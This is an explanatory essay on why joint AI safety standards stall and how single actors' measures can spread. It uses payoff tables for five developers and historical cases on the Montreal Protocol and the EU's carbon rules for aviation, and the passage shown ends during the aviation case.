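# Acting alone or together on AI safety: measures taken by single actors while joint standards are stalled

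## What it means to act alone while a joint standard waits

Companies, states and countries can make artificial intelligence safer by agreeing on common rules or by taking precautions on their own. Common rules have come slowly. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, an article for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2024) described a patchwork of national policies, summit declarations and voluntary codes, most of them with no means of enforcement. Meanwhile, a company can publish limits on what it will release, a US state can pass its own law, and a country can require tests that its neighbours do not. How much good such steps do depends heavily on how others act.

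Countries have already faced this problem over the ozone layer and over carbon from aircraft and ships, and the American states along the Colorado River face it now. It became pressing in AI in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several rival companies voiced support. The obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

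A unilateral measure is a safety measure that one actor, whether a company, a state or a country, adopts without waiting for others to do the same. The European Union's AI Act is an example, if the Union counts as a single actor. It sets rules for developing and using AI within the EU, and the Union passed it without waiting for the United States or China to pass anything similar.

A joint standard is a rule or technical specification that several actors agree to apply. It may be binding or voluntary. For example, the member states of UNESCO (the United Nations body for education, science and culture) adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a voluntary worldwide standard.

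A coalition standard is a joint standard that some actors agree on while others stay out. Sixteen AI companies created one in 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish their risk and safety protocols.

Whether a measure is unilateral or joint depends on which actors one counts. The EU's AI Act is a unilateral measure from the perspective of the United States or China, but it is a joint standard among the EU's member states, with the usual difficulty of getting them all to apply it the same way.

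### Why joint standards stall

Much of the difficulty in agreeing on a joint standard comes from how groups of independent actors decide. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no participant objects, so one reluctant participant can block it. The political scientist Arild Underdal described the consequence, known as the law of the least ambitious program, in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Where management depends on agreement among all significant parties, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out the law's three assumptions: every state to which a decision will apply must consent to it, states judge proposals by their expected consequences, and each state cares only about its own payoff.

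Suppose five companies are negotiating how many weeks of outside testing a new model should undergo before release, and the longest periods they will accept are twelve, ten, eight, six and one. Under consensus they settle on one week. A majority vote could settle on eight. The four willing companies could also agree on six weeks without the fifth, which would be a coalition standard. Underdal allowed for this in later work by giving a veto only to "pivotal" parties, those that an agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

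Negotiators use consensus more than their treaties require. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce counts from a database of international environmental regimes in which the formal rules call for unanimity or consensus in 47 percent of cases, but negotiators use one or the other in 79 percent. They still think that scholars apply Underdal's law too widely. In the 1980s the United Kingdom was the least ambitious party in talks on a European directive about large combustion plants, which required unanimity. Other members compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave way. The order of voting can matter as well. If two parties favour different reforms but each prefers either reform to none, the party whose favourite comes up second can safely veto the first. The second reform then passes, whether or not it is the stricter one.

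A consensus requirement also protects strict rules once they exist. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the economic sanctions on Iraq in 1990, and once they were imposed, any permanent member could keep them in place. Requiring consensus therefore favours existing rules more than it favours laxity. In a new field like AI, where few rules are in force yet, favouring existing rules largely amounts to favouring laxity.

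Climate negotiators have faced this obstacle too. *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (Victor, 2016) describes two ways they responded. They first weakened the terms until the least ambitious countries could accept them, which produced the framework convention. Then, in the Kyoto Protocol, they limited strict duties to a more ambitious subset of countries, which could not work for long because most of the growth in emissions came from the countries left out. The Copenhagen talks ended in gridlock. Victor put more hope in small groups and non-binding pledges, since governments unsure what they can deliver offer more when they do not risk breaking a binding promise. He was writing within months of the Paris climate agreement and thought its success was far from assured.

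Costs also fall unequally. Victor observes that oil exporters had reason to keep any climate agreement as ineffective as possible, because its success would threaten their income. Developing countries wanted richer ones to bear most of the expense. A testing requirement that a large AI company can meet with its existing staff might take a much larger share of a small company's budget.

An actor that cannot see whether others keep a promise has less reason to keep its own. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a study of either-or choices, the economist Thomas Schelling noted that some choices are visible to all, that people can reveal or conceal others, and that nobody can prove a few either way, such as whether someone has fouled a public pond. AI companies train models and use them internally before outsiders see them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a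 fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival can respond, and the more tempting it becomes to break a mutual slowdown.

### Five developers and one measure

A numerical example shows the incentives. Five frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can each adopt a safety measure that lowers the adopter's payoff by 4 and raises the payoff of all five, including the adopter, by 1.5 each, in arbitrary units. The table gives the payoff to any one developer, depending on how many of the other four adopt.

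| Others that adopt | Stay out | Adopt, cost fixed at 4 | Adopt, cost falls by 1 for every other adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

In the fixed-cost case, each developer that adopts bears a cost of 4, and its adoption gives all five developers a benefit of 1.5 each. A lone adopter therefore ends at −2.5. If all five adopt, each receives 7.5 and ends at 3.5, but a developer that stays out while the other four adopt ends at 6. A developer's own adoption brings it only 1.5 for a cost of 4, so staying out is better by 2.5 whatever the others do. Nobody adopts, and all five end at 0 instead of 3.5.

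The developer that collects 6 is free riding, because it benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of a person who breathes air that others have kept clean while continuing to pollute it.

This first version of the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray. For larger groups, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives three conditions: everyone gains as more people cooperate, each person still does better by not cooperating, and every additional cooperator raises the group's total. The game with five developers meets all three, since each adoption yields 7.5 across the group and takes 4 from the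 developer that adopts.

A coalition standard looks feasible here, at least in theory. With three adopters, each ends at 0.5, slightly better than with no standard. Schelling treated this smallest worthwhile coalition as a key feature of such games, and pointed out that its members gain even while they resent the free riders (who get 4.5 each in this example). The coalition is hard to hold together because a member that quits moves from 0.5 to 3, so the three need an enforceable contract or a penalty for leaving.

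Unequal costs make agreement harder still. Suppose the measure costs one of the five developers 9 and still costs the others 4. If all five adopt it, that developer ends at −1.5, so it will object under a consensus rule. The other four gain 3.5 each, or 14 together, so they could pay it a little over 1.5 and still keep most of their gain. Underdal recognised such side-payments as one way to move a reluctant party. But the others must know what the measure really costs that party, which has every reason to exaggerate.

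### When adoption gets cheaper as others join

In the last column of the table, the cost falls by 1 with each additional adopter. This could happen because developers share testing tools, auditors gain practice, or an adopter loses fewer customers when fewer rivals skip the precaution. Schelling's example was a lighthouse that shipowners pay for in equal shares, so each new contributor makes it cheaper for the next one to join.

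If no developer has adopted the standard, the first to adopt still bears a cost of 2.5, so nobody does. If every developer has adopted it, that cost has fallen to zero and each has 7.5, while one that quits drops to 6. Both outcomes are stable because no developer gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each actor is willing to adopt if it is sure that enough others will.

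The tipping threshold is the number of adopters beyond which each remaining actor gains by joining, which here is three. Once three have joined, the fourth developer gets 5 by joining and 4.5 by staying out, and the fifth then gets 7.5 by joining and 6 by staying out. Reaching three is harder. The third developer gets 2.5 by joining and 3 by staying out, so it loses slightly by joining unless the last two follow, which would raise its payoff to 7.5. The first and second developers to join take bigger risks in expecting the others to follow.

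The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change a developer's payoffs or bind its choice, because it prefers to stay out even when it knows all the others will adopt. In an assurance game, it may be enough for people to communicate and come to expect the better outcome, as Schelling wrote of situations with two stable outcomes. A unilateral measure is therefore more promising in an assurance game, since each early adopter brings the threshold nearer and gives the rest some evidence that others are willing to adopt.

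It is often hard to tell whether a real situation is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Schelling opened his article with ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. One of them said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. A player is in a prisoner's dilemma if he believes a helmet slows him down, but in an assurance game if he only fears being laughed at for being the only one wearing it. Spectators can't tell which game he is in because he plays without a helmet in both cases.

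Researchers disagree about which game-theory model fits the competition among AI developers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, or assurance game. This classification applies to the scenarios and is not evidence about actual firms. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) takes the bleaker view that each developer does better by racing, whatever its rivals do.

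Fudenberg and Koh find that whether racing or mutual restraint is stable depends on the level of risk. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed within that range. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and a wider gap never makes it less likely. When risk is low, racing is stable, but lasting mutual restraint between firms that start equally capable is not. When risk is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels of risk both are stable, as they are in the simpler race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

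Suppose two firms start level with each other and with safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the lower rate at which its rival's progress reduces it. If both race at full speed instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Racing is worse for both once the effective rate of disaster exceeds that amount. At moderate risk, however, a firm may keep racing because it expects the other to. This is the same trap as "none adopt" among the five developers.

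Much of the difference between this view and Dasdan's depends on whether a developer expects a disaster to hurt its own profits enough to make restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh count only that private loss, but they note that firms that also cared about harm to society would find restraint easier to sustain.

An actor can also give up more by joining a measure as others join. In Schelling's whaling example, the more the other whalers limit their catch, the more whales are left for anyone who stays outside the scheme. An AI measure that amounts to slowing down could work the same way, since four developers who adopt it could leave a larger market to a fifth who does not.

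### Leakage

Some of the avoided harm may move elsewhere, which the calculation so far leaves out. If one developer refuses to offer a risky service, its customers may buy it from a rival. Leakage, *L*, is the share of the avoided harm that reappears because the activity moves to actors without the measure. The benefit to each of the five developers is then 1.5 × (1 − *L*).

When half the harm leaks (*L* = 0.5), a lone adopter in the fixed-cost game gives each developer a benefit of 0.75 and ends at −3.25 itself. The group gains from the measure only if *L* is below about 0.47, because above that the combined benefit is smaller than the adopter's cost of 4. At *L* = 1 the measure achieves nothing. Above 1 it does net harm, which can happen when customers move to a rival whose practices are more dangerous than the adopter's original ones. At *L* = 1.2, every developer loses 0.3.

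Leakage also raises the tipping threshold. In the game with falling costs, the threshold rises from three adopters to four once more than a third of the harm leaks, because the fourth developer's cost of 1 would then exceed its benefit. This assumes the same leakage at every stage, but in reality the share that leaks should shrink as fewer developers remain outside for the activity to move to. A standard that covers all five leaves no uncovered developer among them for the activity to move to, which is a large part of the case for joint standards over unilateral ones.

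A coalition can fail because outsiders are growing, even if its own measures don't shift any activity to them. In Victor's account, the emissions that made Kyoto fail came mostly from countries that were growing anyway.

### How one actor's measure can reach others

None of this makes a lone measure futile, because it can alter the numbers that other actors face. There are at least five routes.

- By example, an adopter that stays in business shows its rivals that the cost is bearable, and gives them some reason to expect more adopters.
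- Through market access, a large jurisdiction or buyer admits only products that meet its rule, and sellers elsewhere comply to keep the custom.
- Through cheaper technology, an early adopter pays to develop a test, a tool or a substitute that later adopters can get for less.
- With a conditional offer, an actor makes a conditional commitment, a promise to act that takes effect, or lapses, depending on what others do.
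- By imitation in law, legislators elsewhere copy a rule that already exists, which saves them the work of drafting one.

Of these measures, only conditional offers can work without changing the payoffs of the fixed-cost game. If each of the five developers promises to adopt only when the other four do, nobody can free ride, and each chooses between payoffs of 0 and 3.5. The promise helps only if the others can check that it is kept, so hidden conduct is again a problem.

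Market access and imitation make up much of the "Brussels effect", the trade scholar Anu Bradford's phrase for the influence of EU rules on markets and laws abroad. Csernatoni wrote that foreign governments often adopt EU laws because the laws are high-quality and address widely recognised problems. But she was not sure the AI Act would set global norms, partly because China was already writing its own influential rules.

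Acting first can also damage the joint standard that follows, as the economist Michael Hoel showed for pollution cuts made before negotiations. Other actors may therefore copy a measure widely without the talks advancing, and a measure that nobody copies may still shape the final text.

Eight cases follow, three about shared natural resources and five about AI. For each, we need to establish who moved first, what they gave up to do so, who followed, and what happened to the joint standard.

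## The ozone layer: national aerosol bans before the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers first used in refrigerators, because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, foams and, most of all, aerosol spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then starts a chain of reactions that destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. With less ozone overhead, more people get skin cancer and cataracts.

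A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, and no country can keep the benefits of an intact ozone layer to itself. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) calls the ozone layer "the classic example of a public good". In theory, countries acting separately should protect such a good too little, but four countries did act on their own within a few years of Molina and Rowland's paper.

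### The bans and what they left out

In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. The American press covered the ozone question intensely, and consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007). In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in all but essential aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar measures.

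These governments acted on a hypothesis, before anyone had observed CFCs destroying ozone in the stratosphere. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". But the bans required little sacrifice. Other propellants worked, DuPont itself introduced some under consumer pressure, and a household that gave up spray cans lost little. Sunstein reports that American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent, presumably meaning aerosols containing CFCs, since cans with other propellants stayed on sale.

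The American ban covered only the use of CFCs in aerosols. Companies went on using them to cool buildings, blow foam and clean circuit boards, and these uses became large businesses. In 1986, eight years after the ban, the United States still consumed 364,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers), weighted by how much ozone each destroys. That was more than the European Community's 343,000 tonnes or Japan's 135,000. The American share of world CFC use had fallen to about a third, and Europe had overtaken the United States as the main source of emissions. This does not necessarily mean that the ban moved emissions to Europe, because Europe's share would have risen even if its emissions had stayed the same.

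The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, did not follow the American example. Most of its members settled for voluntary emissions codes. People there were fairly indifferent to the ozone question, and industry warned that regulation would cost tens of thousands of jobs. Britain earned foreign exchange by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers.

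### From deadlock to agreement

Talks on an international agreement began in 1981 and went slowly. The Reagan administration was sceptical of new restrictions, and some American delegates said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. A year later the United States changed course and asked other countries to copy its ban. Sunstein points out that this would have cost Americans almost nothing, because they had already paid for their own ban, and that they would have shared in the benefit of the other bans. The Europeans preferred a limit on production capacity.

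Neither side gave way, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments only to take unspecified "appropriate measures" and to cooperate on research. Many people were disappointed that it contained no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. The lack of controls is roughly what Underdal's law of the least ambitious program would predict. However, the convention also set out a procedure for adding binding protocols later. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argues in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000) that this let governments start negotiating before they agreed on the science, and so reach a stronger agreement sooner.

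Two months after the Vienna meeting, the British Antarctic Survey reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by about 40 percent between 1957 and 1984. In 1986 a large international review concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause heavy ozone losses. Sunstein also credits a NASA panel that named CFCs as the main cause of the hole, but the panel reported in 1988, after governments had adopted the Protocol, so it could only have helped with ratification and later tightening.

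American industry changed its position in 1986 too. DuPont backed an international freeze on CFC emissions and announced in October that, with the right incentives, substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years. Sunstein attributes the shift mainly to progress on substitutes, and some Europeans suspected that American firms had developed them in secret.

DeSombre puts the events in the opposite order. DuPont had stopped looking for further substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, once international rules looked likely and stricter American ones looked inevitable. That year an industry alliance was still saying that no fully satisfactory alternatives would be available in the foreseeable future. Her version also makes better commercial sense, because many substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and a company had little reason to develop them unless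 the law would force customers to buy them.

The prospect of more domestic regulation also explains why American producers wanted a treaty. If the United States was going to restrict CFCs further, they wanted their foreign competitors to be bound too. The threat was believable, partly because the government had already acted alone with the 1978 ban. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The 1978 ban had failed to persuade Europe by example, but it helped give American companies an interest in a joint standard.

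### How the Protocol drew countries in

Delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cuts of 95 percent, and the European Community had proposed a freeze. They compromised on halving the production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and freezing three halons.

The Montreal Protocol measured cuts against 1986 levels, so countries got no credit for earlier bans. Suppose two countries each used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1975, half of it in spray cans, and their other uses stayed constant. One banned CFC sprays in 1978 and the other did nothing. By 1986 the first used 50 tonnes, and to halve that it had to cut CFCs in refrigeration, foam or electronics. The second still used 100 tonnes and could halve that by giving up sprays alone. A country that expects a treaty with a recent baseline therefore has a reason to put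 off the easy cuts.

However, Article 2 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* allows parties to take stricter measures than the treaty requires, so the joint standard did not hold back countries that wanted to go further.

Governments also had some protection against being bound while their main competitors stayed out. Under *Article 16*, in UNEP's text of the treaty, the Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989, or later if it took longer for at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, to ratify it. A government that ratified would therefore be bound only if enough others ratified too. The United States and the European Community accounted for about 62 percent of the 1986 consumption of the twenty economies that the OECD lists, so even together they could not bring the treaty into force. If the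 United States had stayed out, nearly everyone else would have had to join for the treaty to take effect.

The condition was met on time, but such clauses do not guarantee much. The Kyoto Protocol also had one, and the protocol did little to change countries' behavior, according to the economist Scott Barrett in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

The Montreal Protocol also put countries that stayed outside it at a trade disadvantage. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from January 1990. A list of products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, took effect in May 1992, and parties then had a year to ban those imports too. The treaty also raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which would have covered much of the electronics trade. In 1993 an expert panel advised that detecting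 traces of CFCs in such goods would cost far more than it was worth, and the parties dropped the idea. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's controls.

The treaty's definition of consumption reinforced the bans. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and shipped 30 to a non-party would have counted 70 tonnes under the old rule and 100 under the new one. Exporters therefore had good reason to urge their customers to join. The parties later banned exports to non-parties.

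Developing countries had caused little of the damage, but their consumption of CFCs was likely to grow fast as more people could afford refrigerators. The Protocol gave those using less than 0.3 kilograms per person a ten-year delay. It also let richer countries exceed their production limits by up to 15 percent of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries and so give them less reason to build their own CFC factories.

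Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol before 1990. India and China, which had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. At a meeting in London in 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of compliance for poorer ones. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China joining. Contributions had passed $2.5 billion by 2009, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*. Membership grew rapidly after the London meeting.

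South Korea is the best evidence that the trade restrictions mattered. Its production of CFCs and halons rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of its switching costs were also well above what it could expect from the Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The OECD lists several other reasons for Korea to join, including technical help and public concern about ozone, so the case is only suggestive.

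The treaty's rules became stricter after countries joined. A two-thirds majority can speed up the schedule for chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. In practice the parties have made these decisions by consensus, but a reluctant government knows that the others could outvote it. By 1992 the parties had replaced the 50 percent cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out in developed countries by the end of 1995.

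Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons fell by 88 percent in the European Union, by 85 percent in Japan, and to zero in the United States. It nearly doubled in China and almost tripled in India, as the delay allowed. The gap between the two schedules also encouraged smuggling, because people could buy CFCs cheaply where they were still legal and sell them where taxes and bans had made them scarce. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to a fifth of the CFCs in use may have been smuggled, though she expected the trade to fade as old car air conditioners wore out. By 2022 every country had ratified the Protocol and the parties had phased out 99 percent of the substances it controls, according to the International Science Council (2022).

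### Why it worked

Barrett calls the trade restrictions the main incentive to join and comply. A threat to cut off trade is often not credible, because carrying it out hurts the country that made it. He argues that this threat was credible because the parties feared that CFC production would move to non-parties, so restricting trade was in their own interest. The restrictions also became more powerful as more countries joined, because each new member shrank the market open to non-parties. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws on Barrett's work, describes this as a tipping point that "all but forced" the remaining countries to join.

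Barrett adds that the restrictions never had to be imposed, because the threat was enough. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's dates, because the import ban applied from January 1990, when China, India and South Korea had not yet joined the protocol. He may mean that the parties never had to single out a country for punishment.

Sunstein starts from what the United States stood to gain. His main evidence is an EPA estimate from the time of the treaty, in billions of 1985 dollars:

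| | Montreal Protocol | United States makes the same cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit was to health. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut. On these figures, acting alone would have returned about $65 for every dollar spent. Unlike the five developers in the fixed-cost game, the United States stood to gain whatever other countries did. Sunstein concludes that ozone did not present a standard prisoner's dilemma.

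The treaty was still worth $2.2 trillion more to the United States than acting alone, at no extra cost. American cuts alone would have slowed ozone loss for a few decades, limiting it to 10.4 percent in 2050, compared with 15.7 percent without any controls. Growth in other countries would then have undone nearly all of that gain, and by 2100 the loss would have reached 49 percent instead of 50. With the treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2 percent.

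The EPA's numbers are open to question because they depend on forecasts running to 2165 and on a low discount rate, which gives more weight to deaths far in the future. Sunstein also allows that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. He thinks what mattered was how officials saw the costs and benefits, and a separate study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument inside the administration. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a Volokh Conspiracy commentary on his paper, objects that national totals are a poor guide to policy because governments do not always act on them.

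A bigger problem for Sunstein's explanation is that the estimate came almost a decade after the aerosol ban, so it cannot explain why the United States moved first. Public alarm and the low cost of giving up spray cans explain that better, as his own history suggests. Nor does the estimate explain why the government left other uses of CFCs alone for most of the following decade, if cutting them was so worthwhile. The estimate also covers only American gains. Sunstein himself says that many other countries would have cut less, or not at all, without an agreement, and that developing countries needed payment.

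Barrett's explanation also does not easily account for the early years. Four countries banned CFC aerosols before there was a treaty, and so before there was any penalty for staying out. The trade restrictions also depended on large markets taking part, so the United States and Europe must have had other reasons to join. Even then, the threat of losing trade did not persuade India and China to join until the Fund was offered. Barrett does count the Fund among the treaty's strengths, and concedes that the conditions were "unusually favourable": ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were affordable, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

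The two explanations fit different countries. Sunstein's accounts for American support in 1987, and Barrett's for countries like South Korea that joined once countries with big markets backed the treaty. Neither does much to explain why the European Community moved from a freeze to a 50 percent cut in 1987 and by 1990 was seeking a full phase-out. Commercial interest may be part of the reason. By then Imperial Chemical Industries had seen that it could make money from substitutes, as DuPont had a few years earlier.

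## Carbon rules for aircraft and ships: the EU acts before the UN agencies

Planes and ships burn much of their fuel between countries, so it is unclear which country should be responsible for the emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required richer countries to limit them through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Both agencies moved slowly, and the European Union introduced its own rules, for flights from 2012 and for ships from 2024. Other governments forced the EU to withdraw most of the aviation rule within a year, but the shipping rules are still in force.

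### Charging foreign airlines

In 2001 ICAO's members endorsed emissions trading for international flights, but by 2004 they had given up on running a worldwide scheme. In 2007 they urged each other not to include foreign airlines in their own schemes without the consent of the airlines' home countries. European governments formally reserved the right to include them without consent, and in 2008 the EU passed a law adding aviation to its Emissions Trading System (ETS).

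The ETS had covered power stations and factories since 2005. The EU caps total emissions and issues allowances up to the cap, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. A company must hand over an allowance for every tonne it emits, and can buy more from companies with some to spare. From January 2012 airlines of any nationality had to hand over allowances for the emissions from every flight that took off or landed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). An airline that fell short owed €100 for each missing allowance and could eventually lose permission to fly there.

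Airlines needed allowances for emissions from the whole flight, including the part outside EU airspace. One flight from San Francisco to London, cited in the court case that followed, released 29 percent of its emissions over the United States, 37 percent over Canada, 25 percent over the high seas and only 9 percent in EU airspace. The EU could, however, exempt flights arriving from a country that took equivalent measures.

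American airlines and their trade association sued in England, and the English court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2011, in case C-366/10, the Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the duty arose only when a plane was at a European airport, and that the EU could set conditions for doing business there even if some of the pollution happened elsewhere. The airlines had also relied on the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO. The Court held that the convention did not bind the EU, which has never joined it, although all the member states have.

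The ruling did not persuade governments outside the EU. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part in the scheme, or to raise fares because of it, without official permission. Later that month 23 governments, including those of China, India, Russia, Japan and the United States, signed a declaration in Moscow that listed possible countermeasures. These included a legal complaint through ICAO, bans on compliance, new charges on European airlines and a halt to talks on new routes. Airbus complained that China was holding up orders for its long-haul jets. The US Congress passed the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act, which allowed the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to comply.

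Chinese airlines could no longer obey both Chinese and EU rules, and European companies with no say in the EU rule stood to lose business over it. Yet the sums were small, since airlines received more than 80 percent of their allowances free at first and the rest cost less than €10 each. The governments that met in Moscow seem to have objected more to the EU's claim that it could set a price for them than to the price itself.

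### Stopping the clock

In November 2012 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to "stop the clock" by not enforcing the rule for a year on flights to and from places outside Europe, so that ICAO could work on a global scheme. President Obama still signed the prohibition act two weeks later. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) attributes the retreat chiefly to pressure from China and the United States.

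The pause was a conditional commitment, since the full rule would return unless ICAO acted. In 2013 ICAO's assembly agreed to design a global scheme, and in 2016 it adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The EU then extended the exemption several times. It now runs until 31 December 2026, according to GreenAir News.

Under CORSIA, airlines buy credits from projects elsewhere that claim to have reduced emissions, but only for the amount by which the industry's emissions exceed a baseline. ICAO first set the baseline at the 2020 level. When the pandemic grounded planes that year, ICAO changed the baseline to 85 percent of the 2019 level, which was far easier to meet. Brazzola gives the figures for both schemes.

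| | EU ETS, flights within Europe | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions an airline must pay for | Every tonne | Its share of the industry's emissions above 85 percent of the 2019 level |
| Price per tonne | €66–93 | $10–22 |
| Coverage | About 64 million tonnes a year | About 60 percent of international aviation emissions |
| Limit on total emissions | A cap that falls over time | None |

If emissions on the routes that CORSIA covers are 10 percent above their 2019 level, about 23 percent of them (25 of every 110 tonnes) are above the baseline. An airline whose flight emits 100 tonnes would then buy 23 credits for roughly $230 to $500. Under the ETS it would need 100 allowances, costing €6,600 to €9,300. If a euro and a dollar are worth about the same, the ETS costs at least 13 times as much.

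The credits are also doubtful. *Flying blind* (2026), by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, claims that most of the credits on sale come from accounting adjustments that a UN review team did not accept as real reductions. The ETS doesn't force planes to emit less either, since an airline can buy allowances that a factory no longer needs. But the cap covers both, so the factory must have cut its own emissions.

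CORSIA covers many routes outside Europe, but it is voluntary until 2027 and leaves out flights to and from Russia, India, Brazil and China. Transport & Environment adds that neither the United States nor China has written it into national law. The EU's move produced a joint standard, but on Europe's own long-haul routes that standard is far weaker than the rule it replaced.

Whether the EU lost from the exchange depends on what would have happened otherwise. ICAO had produced no global scheme in the fifteen years after Kyoto, and it adopted one within four years of the EU's offer to wait. ICAO credits the EU and its members with "an instrumental role in building consensus" for CORSIA. If the realistic alternative was no global scheme, even a weak one was a gain. In the meantime, however, airlines have paid almost nothing for the emissions of European long-haul flights. *Flying blind* estimates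 that exemptions and free allowances saved airlines €8.5 billion in 2025 alone.

### A narrower attempt in 2026

EU law required the Commission to judge by July 2026 whether CORSIA was consistent with the Paris climate agreement and whether participating countries accounted for more than 70 percent of international aviation emissions. If CORSIA fell short, the Commission had to propose extending the ETS. It concluded that CORSIA fell short, and on 17 July it proposed charging for departing flights from 2029, but only those to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt.

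That radius includes Istanbul and Dubai but excludes every airport in the United States and China. The Commission had at first planned to include all departing flights, officials told the *Financial Times*, as cited in Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões, mas evita confronto* (2026). The Commission's transport, industry and trade departments feared retaliation and harm to European airlines. Transport & Environment estimates that the proposal would add about 21 million tonnes a year to the ETS, roughly a quarter of the 80 million that Brazzola says a rule for all departures would add.

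The limit also deals with a form of leakage. If the rule covered all departures, a passenger flying from Paris to Singapore could avoid part of the charge by changing planes in Dubai, because only the flight to Dubai would count. With the 5,000-kilometre limit, the direct flight is exempt but the flight to Dubai is not, so changing planes there does not reduce the charge.

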